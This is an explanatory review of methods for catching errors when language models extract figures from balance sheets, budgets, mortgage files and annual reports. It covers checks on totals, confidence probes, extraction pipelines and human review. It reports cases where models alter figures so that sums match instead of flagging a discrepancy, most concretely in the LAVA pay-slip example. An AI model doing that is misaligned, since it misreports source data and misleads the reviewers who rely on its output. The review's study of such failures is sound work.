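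The feedback raised the share of completely correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5. But some sets of documents contained deliberate contradictions, and the right response to those was to report the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet. The models did worse at this with the feedback, and their scores fell by 13 points for Gemini, 17 for Qwen and 52 for Claude Haiku. Only 23 sets contained contradictions, so these falls represent three, four and 12 answers, and only the last is large enough to be convincing.

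Tumpati and colleagues think the reported differences push models towards making the figures agree. In extraction, this could turn one error into two. Suppose a model misreads inventory as 255 on the invented sheet and is told that its current assets are 15 too high. It could correct inventory to 240, or it could lower receivables to 325, which would also pass the check (120 + 325 + 255 = 700) but leave two figures wrong. It would be safer to ask the model to reread all four figures from the page without telling it the size of the gap.

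## Predicting errors from the model's own signals

Checking sums can't catch every misreading, but signals from the model itself may help identify wrong answers. Researchers have tested the model's stated confidence, the probability it assigns to each piece of its answer, agreement between its repeated answers, and patterns in its internal calculations. These signals often rank correct answers above wrong ones better than chance would, but most of them indicate high confidence when a model makes the same misreading every time. A classifier that uses the internal calculations does better on such errors, but it works much less well on material unlike its training examples, and none of the studies below tested it on an unfamiliar layout.

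### What each signal measures

Suppose an analyst asks for the invented company's total assets in 2025, and the model returns the 2024 figure, 1,180, instead of 1,200.

If the analyst asks the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, the rating is generated text like the answer itself, so a model that has read the wrong column may well write 95.

Token probability doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. The model calculates a probability for each token, or fragment, of its answer. The usual score averages these probabilities:

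```
INVENTED EXAMPLE: probability of each token in "1,180"

"1"      1.00
","      1.00
"180"    0.55

Average (geometric mean):  (1.00 x 1.00 x 0.55)^(1/3) = 0.82
Lowest:                    0.55
```

The model was almost undecided between "180" and "200". The lowest token probability shows this, but the average obscures it because both figures begin with "1,", which gets a high probability either way. If the model consistently reads the 2024 column, however, "180" might get a probability of 0.99, and neither score would indicate an error. Lonkar similarly notes that in bookkeeping, high confidence in the tokens does not show that the system has the relation between debit and credit right.

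Another method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Five answers of 1,200 and three of 1,180 would show that the model is uncertain, but it would appear certain if all eight were 1,180.

A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes for each token. It uses answers marked right or wrong to learn which activation patterns tend to accompany errors. It can therefore detect a misreading even if the model makes it every time, as long as the misreading comes with such a pattern.

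If a file converter has put the 2024 figure under the 2025 heading, these signals are unlikely to help predict the error, because a model that gives that figure for 2025 has read its input correctly.

### Confidence scores for extracted fields

Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tested several signals on invoices from DocILE, the varied set of business documents described earlier. GPT-4o extracted 1,339 fields and got about a quarter of them wrong. Kumar trained classifiers on 1,072 of these fields and tested them on the other 267.

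The scores below are AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be an error than a randomly chosen right one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement between five answers | 0.744 |
| Classifier using token probabilities | 0.880 |
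| Classifier using OCR signals | 0.896 |
| Classifier using all signals | 0.928 |

The classifiers did better partly because they learned from marked examples. The one based on token probabilities also used more information than an average, including the lowest probability in each answer.

Kumar argues that most extraction errors begin with hard-to-read pages. A model can copy garbled OCR text with high token probabilities, so OCR quality predicts errors better than those probabilities do.

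The full system also has GPT-4o read each invoice in two ways. The first prompt lists the fields to fill in by name, and the second tells the model to list the values it finds on the page. If only the first produces a value, the model may have made it up to fill the field. On the invented balance sheet, this comparison might catch the made-up goodwill figure, but it would miss a wrong-year figure if both readings used the same column.

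Without retraining, the system scored 0.858 on 828 fields from shop receipts. This is encouraging for unfamiliar layouts, since poor OCR is a warning sign on any document. The result is less relevant to a clean spreadsheet, where there is no OCR and the likely error is reading a legible figure from the wrong cell.

The paper reports 99.1% accuracy on the 80% of fields with the highest scores, which can't be right. Only 73.4% of all the test fields were correct, so even a perfect ranking would give about 92%. The 99.1% probably applies to a smaller group of fields.

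### Errors that a model repeats every time

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested whether a probe can find errors that repeated answers don't reveal. The test used about 6,110 questions from FinQA and 1,138 from TAT-QA, the company-report collections mentioned earlier. Each question came with an excerpt containing a table in text form, and required a calculation from one to three figures, such as a percentage change. The models tested were Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

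Each model answered every question once. Wang then reran all the questions the model got wrong, and a sample of those it got right, eight times each. Wang called an answer confident if all eight repeats matched it. On FinQA, 19% of Qwen3's answers, 14% of Gemma's and 5% of Llama's were confident and wrong. Even when all eight repeats agreed, 15–23% of answers were wrong.

#### How the probe works

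The probe uses activations from a layer two thirds of the way through the model. Each token has 3,584 or 4,096 numbers there, depending on the model. The probe averages each number over all the tokens that the model generated, including its written reasoning, and combines the averages into one score:

```
z     = w1*h1 + w2*h2 + ... + b
score = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))
```

Here *h1*, *h2* and so on are the averaged activations, and the probe learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from answers marked right or wrong. A score near 1 means the answer is probably right.

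Wang compared the probe with three scores based on token probability and with P(True), a numerical version of stated confidence. To compute P(True), Wang showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability the model gave to "True" relative to "False". Wang also trained a classifier on all four scores.

These are the AUROC scores for confident answers on FinQA:

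| Model | Best single score | Four scores combined | Probe before answering | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The probe clearly beats the other signals, but much of what it detects may be that a question is difficult for the model, rather than that a particular figure is wrong. In a smaller pilot, Wang trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3 with random weights, and it still reached 0.625, presumably by picking up features of the text that go with hard questions. The probe that reads activations before the model starts its answer also does nearly as well as the one that reads the answer.

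On TAT-QA, the probe's lead among confident answers was 0.06 to 0.12, but each model gave only 44 to 74 confident wrong answers, too few to establish an advantage.

#### Misreadings and scale errors

Wang also sorted the FinQA errors by type. Selection errors are the closest to misreadings. In these, a figure needed for the calculation is missing from the model's reasoning, often because the model used another row or period. They made up 27–38% of the confident errors. The probe scored 0.66 to 0.76 on them, against 0.57 to 0.69 for the four combined scores. The probe's lead was larger on calculation and sign errors, but it had no consistent lead on scale errors.

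The study is a poor test of scale errors because its grading accepts answers that are off by a factor of exactly a thousand. Most of the answers that passed only because of lenient grading were harmless, such as 5% instead of 0.05. When Wang counted the doubtful ones as wrong, the probe still outperformed the alternatives.

Checking the 20% of Qwen3's FinQA answers that the probe ranked as most suspicious would find 45% of all the errors. Checking the same number of answers would find 37% of the errors if they were ranked by P(True) and 20% if they were chosen at random. The probe's gain is useful, but more than half of the errors would still be missed. Results might differ for larger models or for questions that only require copying a figure.

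### Documents unlike the training examples

Wang kept all the questions about a document together, so the probe was always tested on documents that were not in its training data. But the test documents came from the same collection as the training documents, and Wang did not change any layouts or hold out any templates.

The closest thing to such a test was training the probe on FinQA and using it on TAT-QA, or the reverse. This lowered AUROC by about 0.07 to 0.16, and the probe usually did worse than token probabilities or P(True). A probe whose AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.63 would be no better than the one trained on random weights. The collections differ in their questions as well as their documents, so the drop can't be attributed to layout alone. Still, a bank that receives a new type of fund spreadsheet shouldn't rely on a probe trained on annual reports.

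Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found the same weakness in a much larger experiment, which tested over 2,000 probes on general questions and summaries instead of accounts. Their score is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. With short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a simple probe scored 0.63 when its training and test questions came from the same dataset. Its score fell to 0.46 when it was trained on a mixture of other datasets, and to 0.26 when it was trained on one other dataset of the same kind. The probability of the whole answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57 throughout.

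A probe trained on the new material can detect errors in it, so the activations still contain information about errors, but the pattern that marks an error changes. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) also finds that this pattern differs between subject areas, though it suggests that a simple probe can adapt with few new examples.

In the same work, a probe trained on prepared pairs of right and wrong answers scored an AUROC of 0.943 on such pairs but only 0.477, about chance, on answers a model had generated itself. A firm should therefore train a probe on its model's real misreadings rather than on correct answers with altered figures.

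The results in *Dissecting the Ledger* (Mirajkar, 2025) seem more promising, but they are too little evidence to guide the design of a checker for modern models. A probe trained on questions about company finance was 98% accurate on questions about share trading, but the questions were synthetic and the model was GPT-2 XL, from 2019. Mirajkar also claims to have located a layer that produces arithmetic errors, because switching it off reduced the probability the model assigned to a wrong answer from 5.2% to 0.95%, a relative drop of 81.8%. The paper does not show that the right answer became more likely.

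### When the model is closed

Only someone who runs a model can read its activations, so firms that use Claude, GPT or Gemini through an online service cannot use ordinary probes. Even token probabilities may be unavailable. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models and some reasoning models from OpenAI and Google do not provide them.

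A probe can use the activations of a different model from the one that wrote the answer. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) gave an open model the source text, the question and another model's finished answer, then trained a probe on the open model's activations. Across four open models, the probes detected answers that the source did not support with an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894. When the researchers asked the same models whether the answer was unsupported, the scores were 0.418 to 0.728, though a better prompt might have raised them.

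The test material was not financial, and the system cuts off any input longer than 4,096 tokens, so it could handle a page of accounts but not a whole annual report.

Goh and Mueller's method, CONSTRUCT, needs no activations or token probabilities. A model receives the original prompt and the extracted fields, and grades the extraction in five separate calls. In some calls it grades the extraction as a whole, and in others it checks each field for errors. The system then averages the results into a score for each field. Goh and Mueller, who work for the software company Cleanlab, report that CONSTRUCT finds errors more reliably than existing techniques. But the grading model works from the same text as the model it checks, so a column that shifted during conversion could mislead both.

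### Spotting wrong answers about long filings

*PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge answers about US regulatory filings. Each item contains a question, an excerpt and an answer that is either correct or deliberately wrong. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the benchmark's construction. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the answers from excerpts of about 500 tokens, and human experts checked a subset. Ji, Seyler and colleagues then surrounded each excerpt with more text from real filings, up to 30,000 tokens, and placed the evidence near the beginning, middle or end.

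According to Thrift's (2026) summary of *PHANTOM* (NeurIPS 2025), Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had an F1 of 0.882 when judging answers about short excerpts, and the version without extended reasoning had 0.848. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.916, but it had written the answers it was judging. Qwen-2.5-7B did only slightly better than guessing. All the models did worse with longer texts.

Even the better scores may be a poor measure of reading, because the wrong answers are much longer than the right ones. Chen and colleagues found that, across 15,443 pairs, wrong answers averaged 76.5 words and right ones 35.0. No wrong answer had fewer than 28 words, while half of the right ones had 25 or fewer. A rule that flagged every answer of 28 words or more would have an F1 of at least 0.80 without using the filing. The comparison is rough, because the pairs include the longer texts. Length would not help identify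 errors when the answer is a single figure from a balance sheet.

Chen and colleagues also generated new wrong answers of nine types and tested a detector on them. It missed 6.8% of the answers with wrong numbers. For wrong dates and periods, one table in the paper gives a miss rate of 11.1% and another implies a rate of zero. The detector's overall accuracy was 80.2%, but about 89% of the answers in the test were wrong, so flagging every answer as wrong would have scored higher.

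A revised detector reached 95.6%, but its first step compares each answer with both the filing and the correct answer, which a firm doesn't have when it extracts figures from a new balance sheet.

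## Extraction systems that check totals and send doubtful figures to people

Neither checking totals nor using confidence signals catches every misreading, so several working systems combine different checks and send a person any figures that fail. This section covers three, built for Indian state budgets, Canadian mortgage files and companies' annual reports. Two of the studies compared alternative designs, and in both, much of the gain came from keeping a page's layout intact when converting it to text. Checking totals is mainly useful for showing a reviewer where to look. None of the three studies measured how well reviewers check the figures they are sent.

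### The Karnataka budget

The Indian state of Karnataka publishes its finances as long PDFs. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* describes using Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn the seven volumes for 2020–21, 1,054 pages in all, into datasets. Like balance sheets, the spending tables in these volumes have subtotals inside totals, but they have more levels than most company accounts.

The researchers first give the model a whole volume and an explanation of the state's accounting categories, and have it draft a list of columns for each of five types of table. They then show it sample pages and have it write the extraction prompt.

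Next, a program converts each page to an image, so that the model has to read what is visible on the page. The PDFs already contain text, but they often store the state's own language with the wrong character codes, so extracting the text produces gibberish.

Many tables run over several pages, and a middle page may not show which category its amounts belong to. The model therefore reads the pages in order and receives the previous page's data with each new page. This could also carry mistakes forward, though the study doesn't report whether it did. Finally, a cleaning program uses each row's type (header, data or total) to move values that are in the wrong column.

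#### Testing without an answer key

Nobody had a correct copy of the data to compare with the result, so the researchers tested it against itself. This invented extract has the same kind of structure as the budget, which has six levels:

```
INVENTED EXAMPLE

Detailed table, page 40
  Minor head 101: District courts
    Detailed head 01: Offices
      Salaries        410
      Travel           35
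      Rent             55
      Total 01        500
    Detailed head 02: Repairs
      Materials        80
      Total 02         80
    Total 101         580

Summary table, page 3
  101 District courts   580
```

One check adds up the lowest items and compares the result with the total above them (410 + 35 + 55 = 500). The other compares a total that appears in two tables, here 580 on pages 40 and 3. Over the seven volumes, the results were:

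| Check | Number | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest items add up to their total | 1,634 | 1,304 | 79.8% |
| Two tables give the same total | 677 | 648 | 95.7% |
| Both | 2,311 | 1,952 | 84.5% |

The share of correct figures is probably much higher than 84.5%, because one wrong figure can fail a whole check, and each check seems to cover four columns of amounts. Suppose a check covers five items and their total in four columns, or 24 figures. If each figure has an independent 99% chance of being right, only 79% of such checks will pass. A pass doesn't prove the figures are right, though, since some errors leave every sum intact.

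For each failure, the program prints the category, the total, the page and the columns that disagree. For "Total 09" on page 3 of the first volume, for example, the 2018–19 accounts and the 2020–21 budget matched, but the original and revised budgets for 2019–20 did not. A reviewer can go straight to those two columns, and a researcher studying a different part of the budget can ignore the problem.

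The researchers also compared the hierarchy of categories in different tables, ignoring the amounts. The share that matched exactly ranged from 73.68% to 96.77%, depending on the volume. Volume 2 had the lowest share but passed 87% of its numerical checks, while Volume 5 had the highest but passed only 81%. The two tests evidently find different faults, since a misplaced category may not change any sum.

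That leaves 359 failed numerical checks. The study doesn't report how many came from the model, how many from the cleaning program and how many from mistakes in the state's own tables. It reports that page images work better than PDFs or OCR text but gives no scores for the alternatives, so its results can't show which step prevented the most errors.

### Rules for mortgage files

*LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the Canadian bank BMO to check the documents in mortgage applications. A typical check is whether the closing balance on a bank statement equals the opening balance plus deposits minus withdrawals.

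LAVA first selects the relevant documents and the rules that apply to them. It converts each document into HTML-like markup that records tables, sections and the links between labels and values. It then adds explanations of specialist terms and determines whether each rule requires arithmetic.

For an arithmetic rule, a language model writes a formula and a calculator evaluates it. A second model call checks that the formula fits the rule and can send it back up to twice. All other rules go to the Symbolic Reasoner. Despite its name, this is a general language model with a detailed prompt, so its verdicts can be wrong in the same ways as any other model answer.

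The test used about 1,000 scanned documents, several dozen rules and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers compared LAVA with three simpler set-ups in which the same model received OCR text without the markup. On arithmetic rules with extra conditions, such as an instruction to round the result, the best simpler set-up made up content in 15% of responses, compared with 5% for LAVA. On unusual cases under the same rules, the lowest error rate among the simpler set-ups was 86%, compared with 8% for LAVA.

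To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed or replaced them one at a time. These are the percentages of responses that did not exactly match the correct answer:

| Version | Conditional rules | Multi-step rules | Arithmetic | Arithmetic with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LAVA | 3 | 28 | 5 | 7 |
| No added explanations | 15 | 45 | 5 | 12 |
| No calculator | 3 | 29 | 10 | 56 |
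| Markdown instead of LAVA's markup | 25 | 54 | 5 | 55 |
| Plain text with spacing | 63 | 58 | 8 | 48 |
| Page image only | 65 | 67 | 9 | 66 |

Layout had the broadest effect. Replacing the markup with Markdown raised the error rate in three of these four categories, and it hurt arithmetic with conditions almost as much as removing the calculator did. The Markdown version still had the calculator, but a calculator can't help if the formula contains a figure from the wrong column. The calculator mattered a great deal for arithmetic with conditions and very little in the other categories.

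Some of these failures may be harmless, since an answer in the wrong format also counts as a mismatch. The experiment skipped LAVA's first stage and gave every version the right rules for each document, so the results don't show how well the system would choose them.

Even the full system failed on 28% of multi-step rules. One such rule requires the pay period number on a pay slip to fit the dates and the pay frequency.

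### Whole statements from annual reports

The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on balance sheets. It describes a system that copies every line of the balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement from annual reports that can be hundreds of pages long.

A parser first converts every page to text, with tables in HTML. A second program finds the three statements by searching for their usual headings in Chinese and English, and for pages with a similar meaning in case a heading is abbreviated or missing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then copies each line item's label, page number, amounts for both years and any note reference.

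The last step checks that each subtotal matches the sum of its items and that total assets equal liabilities plus mezzanine equity plus equity. Mezzanine equity, which falls between debt and ordinary equity, includes shares that the holders can make the company buy back. A checker that left it out would reject correct balance sheets from companies that have it.

The researchers kept everything except the parser the same and got these F1 scores:

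| Parser | Balance sheet | Income statement | Cash flow statement | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Parser2-Flash, with extra training | 98.35 | 89.50 | 99.30 | 95.75 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 95.67 | 89.40 | 96.13 | 93.73 |
| MinerU2.5 | 95.50 | 82.60 | 96.50 | 91.50 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 93.73 | 82.03 | 94.90 | 90.23 |

The differences must come from the parser. According to the report, the weaker parsers more often merged cells or broke up tables without ruled lines, which attached amounts to the wrong dates. But Infinity-Parser2-Flash had extra training on the company's collection of financial tables, and there is no score for it without that training. The gain might come from familiarity with similar tables, and a rival parser with the same training might do as well.

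The experiment also includes no score without the checks on totals, so it doesn't show how much they contribute. The report doesn't explain what happens when a check fails. Recall on balance sheets was 97.55%, so about one expected entry in 40 was missing or wrong. Many of those errors should leave a subtotal that doesn't match its entries, and a system that sent them to a reviewer might score higher.

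### Too many prohibitions in the prompt

Some misreadings are predictable. For example, a model asked for a company's short-term debt may return the limit on an unused credit line. The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to do this, but that can backfire.

Nair and Shraga (2026), in *Resolving the Missing Financial Data Crisis*, asked models to extract four kinds of figure from passages of US annual reports. An answer counted only if the amount, the year and the label for whether it covered the whole group were all correct. The researchers then added prohibitions to the prompt, such as an instruction to ignore tax credits when looking for research spending. These are the F1 scores for Llama-3 8B before and after:

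| Figure | Original prompt | With prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term debt | 40.29 | 31.08 |
| Research and development | 34.48 | 27.91 |
| Credit facilities | 34.62 | 18.95 |

For short-term debt, precision rose from 44.12% to 52.17%, but recall fell from 37.14% to 22.58%. The model returned fewer wrong figures but also rejected many correct ones. Nair and Shraga call this "constraint paralysis" and suggest that too many rules disrupt the model's attention. They did not examine its attention, and a simpler explanation is that the model applied the prohibitions too broadly.

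The paper concludes that small models have this weakness and that Llama-3.3 70B does not. But it gives before-and-after scores only for the 8B model, and its methods section says that the larger models were given the earlier prompts, from before the problem appeared, so the comparison can't show that they would do better. Each score also comes from a single run on about 100 passages labelled by one person.

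All these models are old, and instructions don't always do harm. The single warning about damaged tables, described earlier, helped the stronger models. Still, it seems sensible to add prohibitions one at a time and to watch recall as well as precision. Another option is to leave the prohibitions out of the extraction prompt and check the answer against each one afterwards, much as LAVA tests one rule at a time.

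### Linking each figure to its place on the page

An example in the LAVA paper shows why a correct sum is not enough. A pay slip lists five deductions that add up to $7,733.44, but the total on the slip is $7,633.44. The system should report the difference, but it instead changes one deduction from $660.50 to $560.50, which makes the sum match the total.

A reviewer who sees only the numbers will find nothing wrong. If the system also has to show where each number came from, it can't point to $560.50, because that amount isn't on the slip.

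Lonkar proposes a record for each figure that includes its place on the page, the exact text, the converted value, and its role and unit. The record should also say if the text is illegible, ambiguous or absent. For inventory on the invented balance sheet, it might look like this:

```
INVENTED EXAMPLE

Item:     Inventory, 31 December 2025
Text:     240
Value:    240,000 dollars
Place:    page 52, box from (310, 205) to (350, 217)
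Scale:    "in thousands of dollars", page 52, below the title
Status:   legible
```

With the box drawn on the page image, a reviewer can spot several errors that leave the totals intact:

| Error | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Receivables returned as inventory | The box is in the row labelled "Receivables" |
| 2024 figure returned for 2025 | The box is in the 2024 column |
| Scale missed | The record has no scale note, or the value doesn't match it |
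| Figure altered to fit a total | The text in the box is different, or there is no box |

A link can't reveal a row that the system left out, because a missing figure has no box to link to. Checking totals is a better way to catch omissions, which can be common in long documents. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) found in *ExtractBench*, a benchmark of business documents, that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those of more than 50. General models often stopped before the end of a long list.

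#### Finding the right place

The simplest way to link an extracted value to the page is to search the page's OCR text for it. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) rejects any value that doesn't appear there word for word. This blocks most invented amounts, but it also blocks figures that the model read correctly from the image and the OCR program misread. Sending such figures to a person would be better than deleting them.

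A text search can also find several matches or none. The invented company's share capital was 560 in both years, so a search for 560 finds two places and doesn't show which one the model used. A search for 240,000 finds nothing, because the page has 240. In a test for *VERDICT* (2026), text search found no match for 688 of the 1,263 values in one currency column because the extraction system had reformatted them. Keeping the original text next to the converted value, as in the record above, avoids this problem.

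In the same work, a model trained to locate values found the right place for 85.2% of fields on documents like those in its training data, compared with 56.5% for text search. On FormNLU, a separate collection of forms, text search did better, with 68.6% against the model's 58.6%. A trained locator may therefore be least reliable when the layout is new.

A link can itself be wrong. *ParseBench* (2026) points out that a parser can produce perfectly readable text and still assign it to the wrong part of the page. Many systems provide no precise links at all. The general vision-language models and coding agents in ExtractBench did not return the position of individual words, so users who need it have to turn to specialised services. (The benchmark's makers sell one of these services, and it came first in their ranking.)

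### Choosing what people check

If a person has to check every figure, the system saves little work, so it needs a rule for which figures to accept automatically. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, developed one at the Singapore bank OCBC. Their program estimates the chance that each value is right from three kinds of evidence:

- whether the text is legible and the OCR program agrees with the model
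- whether the value is where similar past documents have it
- whether it passes checks on format and sums, and a second model gives the same answer

The bank's program accepts values that score above a threshold and sends the rest to people. The researchers set the threshold on documents with known answers, so that at most 10% of the accepted values would be wrong. On invoices and advertising orders, the program could accept 49–72% of values. When it used the models' own confidence signals instead, it could accept only 0.1–7.0%.

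An error rate of up to 10% among accepted values is far too high for most uses of a balance sheet, and a stricter limit would send more figures to people. The limit is also reliable only if new documents are similar to those used to set the threshold.

The evidence about position matters for unfamiliar layouts because the program lowers its confidence when it finds few similar pages in its records, and so sends more of the new document to a reviewer. This is safe, but it means the system saves the least work on the most difficult layouts.

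On a balance sheet, this evidence might reveal a figure from the wrong year, because the 2024 column is further from the row labels than the 2025 column. It would probably miss a figure from the wrong row. The program measures the distance to the nearest label but ignores the label's text, and the receivables figure is as close to its label as the inventory figure is to its own.

#### How much the reviewer adds

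Suppose a system extracts 1,000 figures and gets 30 wrong. Its checks flag 20 of the 30, and the reviewer corrects 18 of those. Twelve errors remain, ten of which the reviewer never saw, so better checks would help more than a more careful reviewer. If the reviewer corrected only half of the flagged errors, a more careful reviewer could help more. A firm therefore needs to know both what share of errors its checks flag and what share of those its reviewer corrects.

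The tests of LAVA and Infinity-Parser2 measure only the software, and the Karnataka study ends with the list of failures. The LEDGER annotators described earlier provide a little evidence about people. They disagreed about roughly one table in eight, even though they all had the original page. This measures agreement on whole tables, so it doesn't show what share of wrong figures a reviewer would catch.

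Managers may be too ready to skip human review. *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) reports an August survey by Workiva, which sells reporting software. In the survey, 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in AI output without human review, yet 26% said internal audits had found AI errors that reached boards or outsiders.

A bank can test its reviewers by adding known errors to their queue and counting how many they correct. The planted errors should look like real misreadings, such as last year's inventory or the figure one row down, because an amount with a stray letter is much easier to catch. The bank should also plant some errors among the figures that passed every check, to see whether reviewers still compare those figures with the page.
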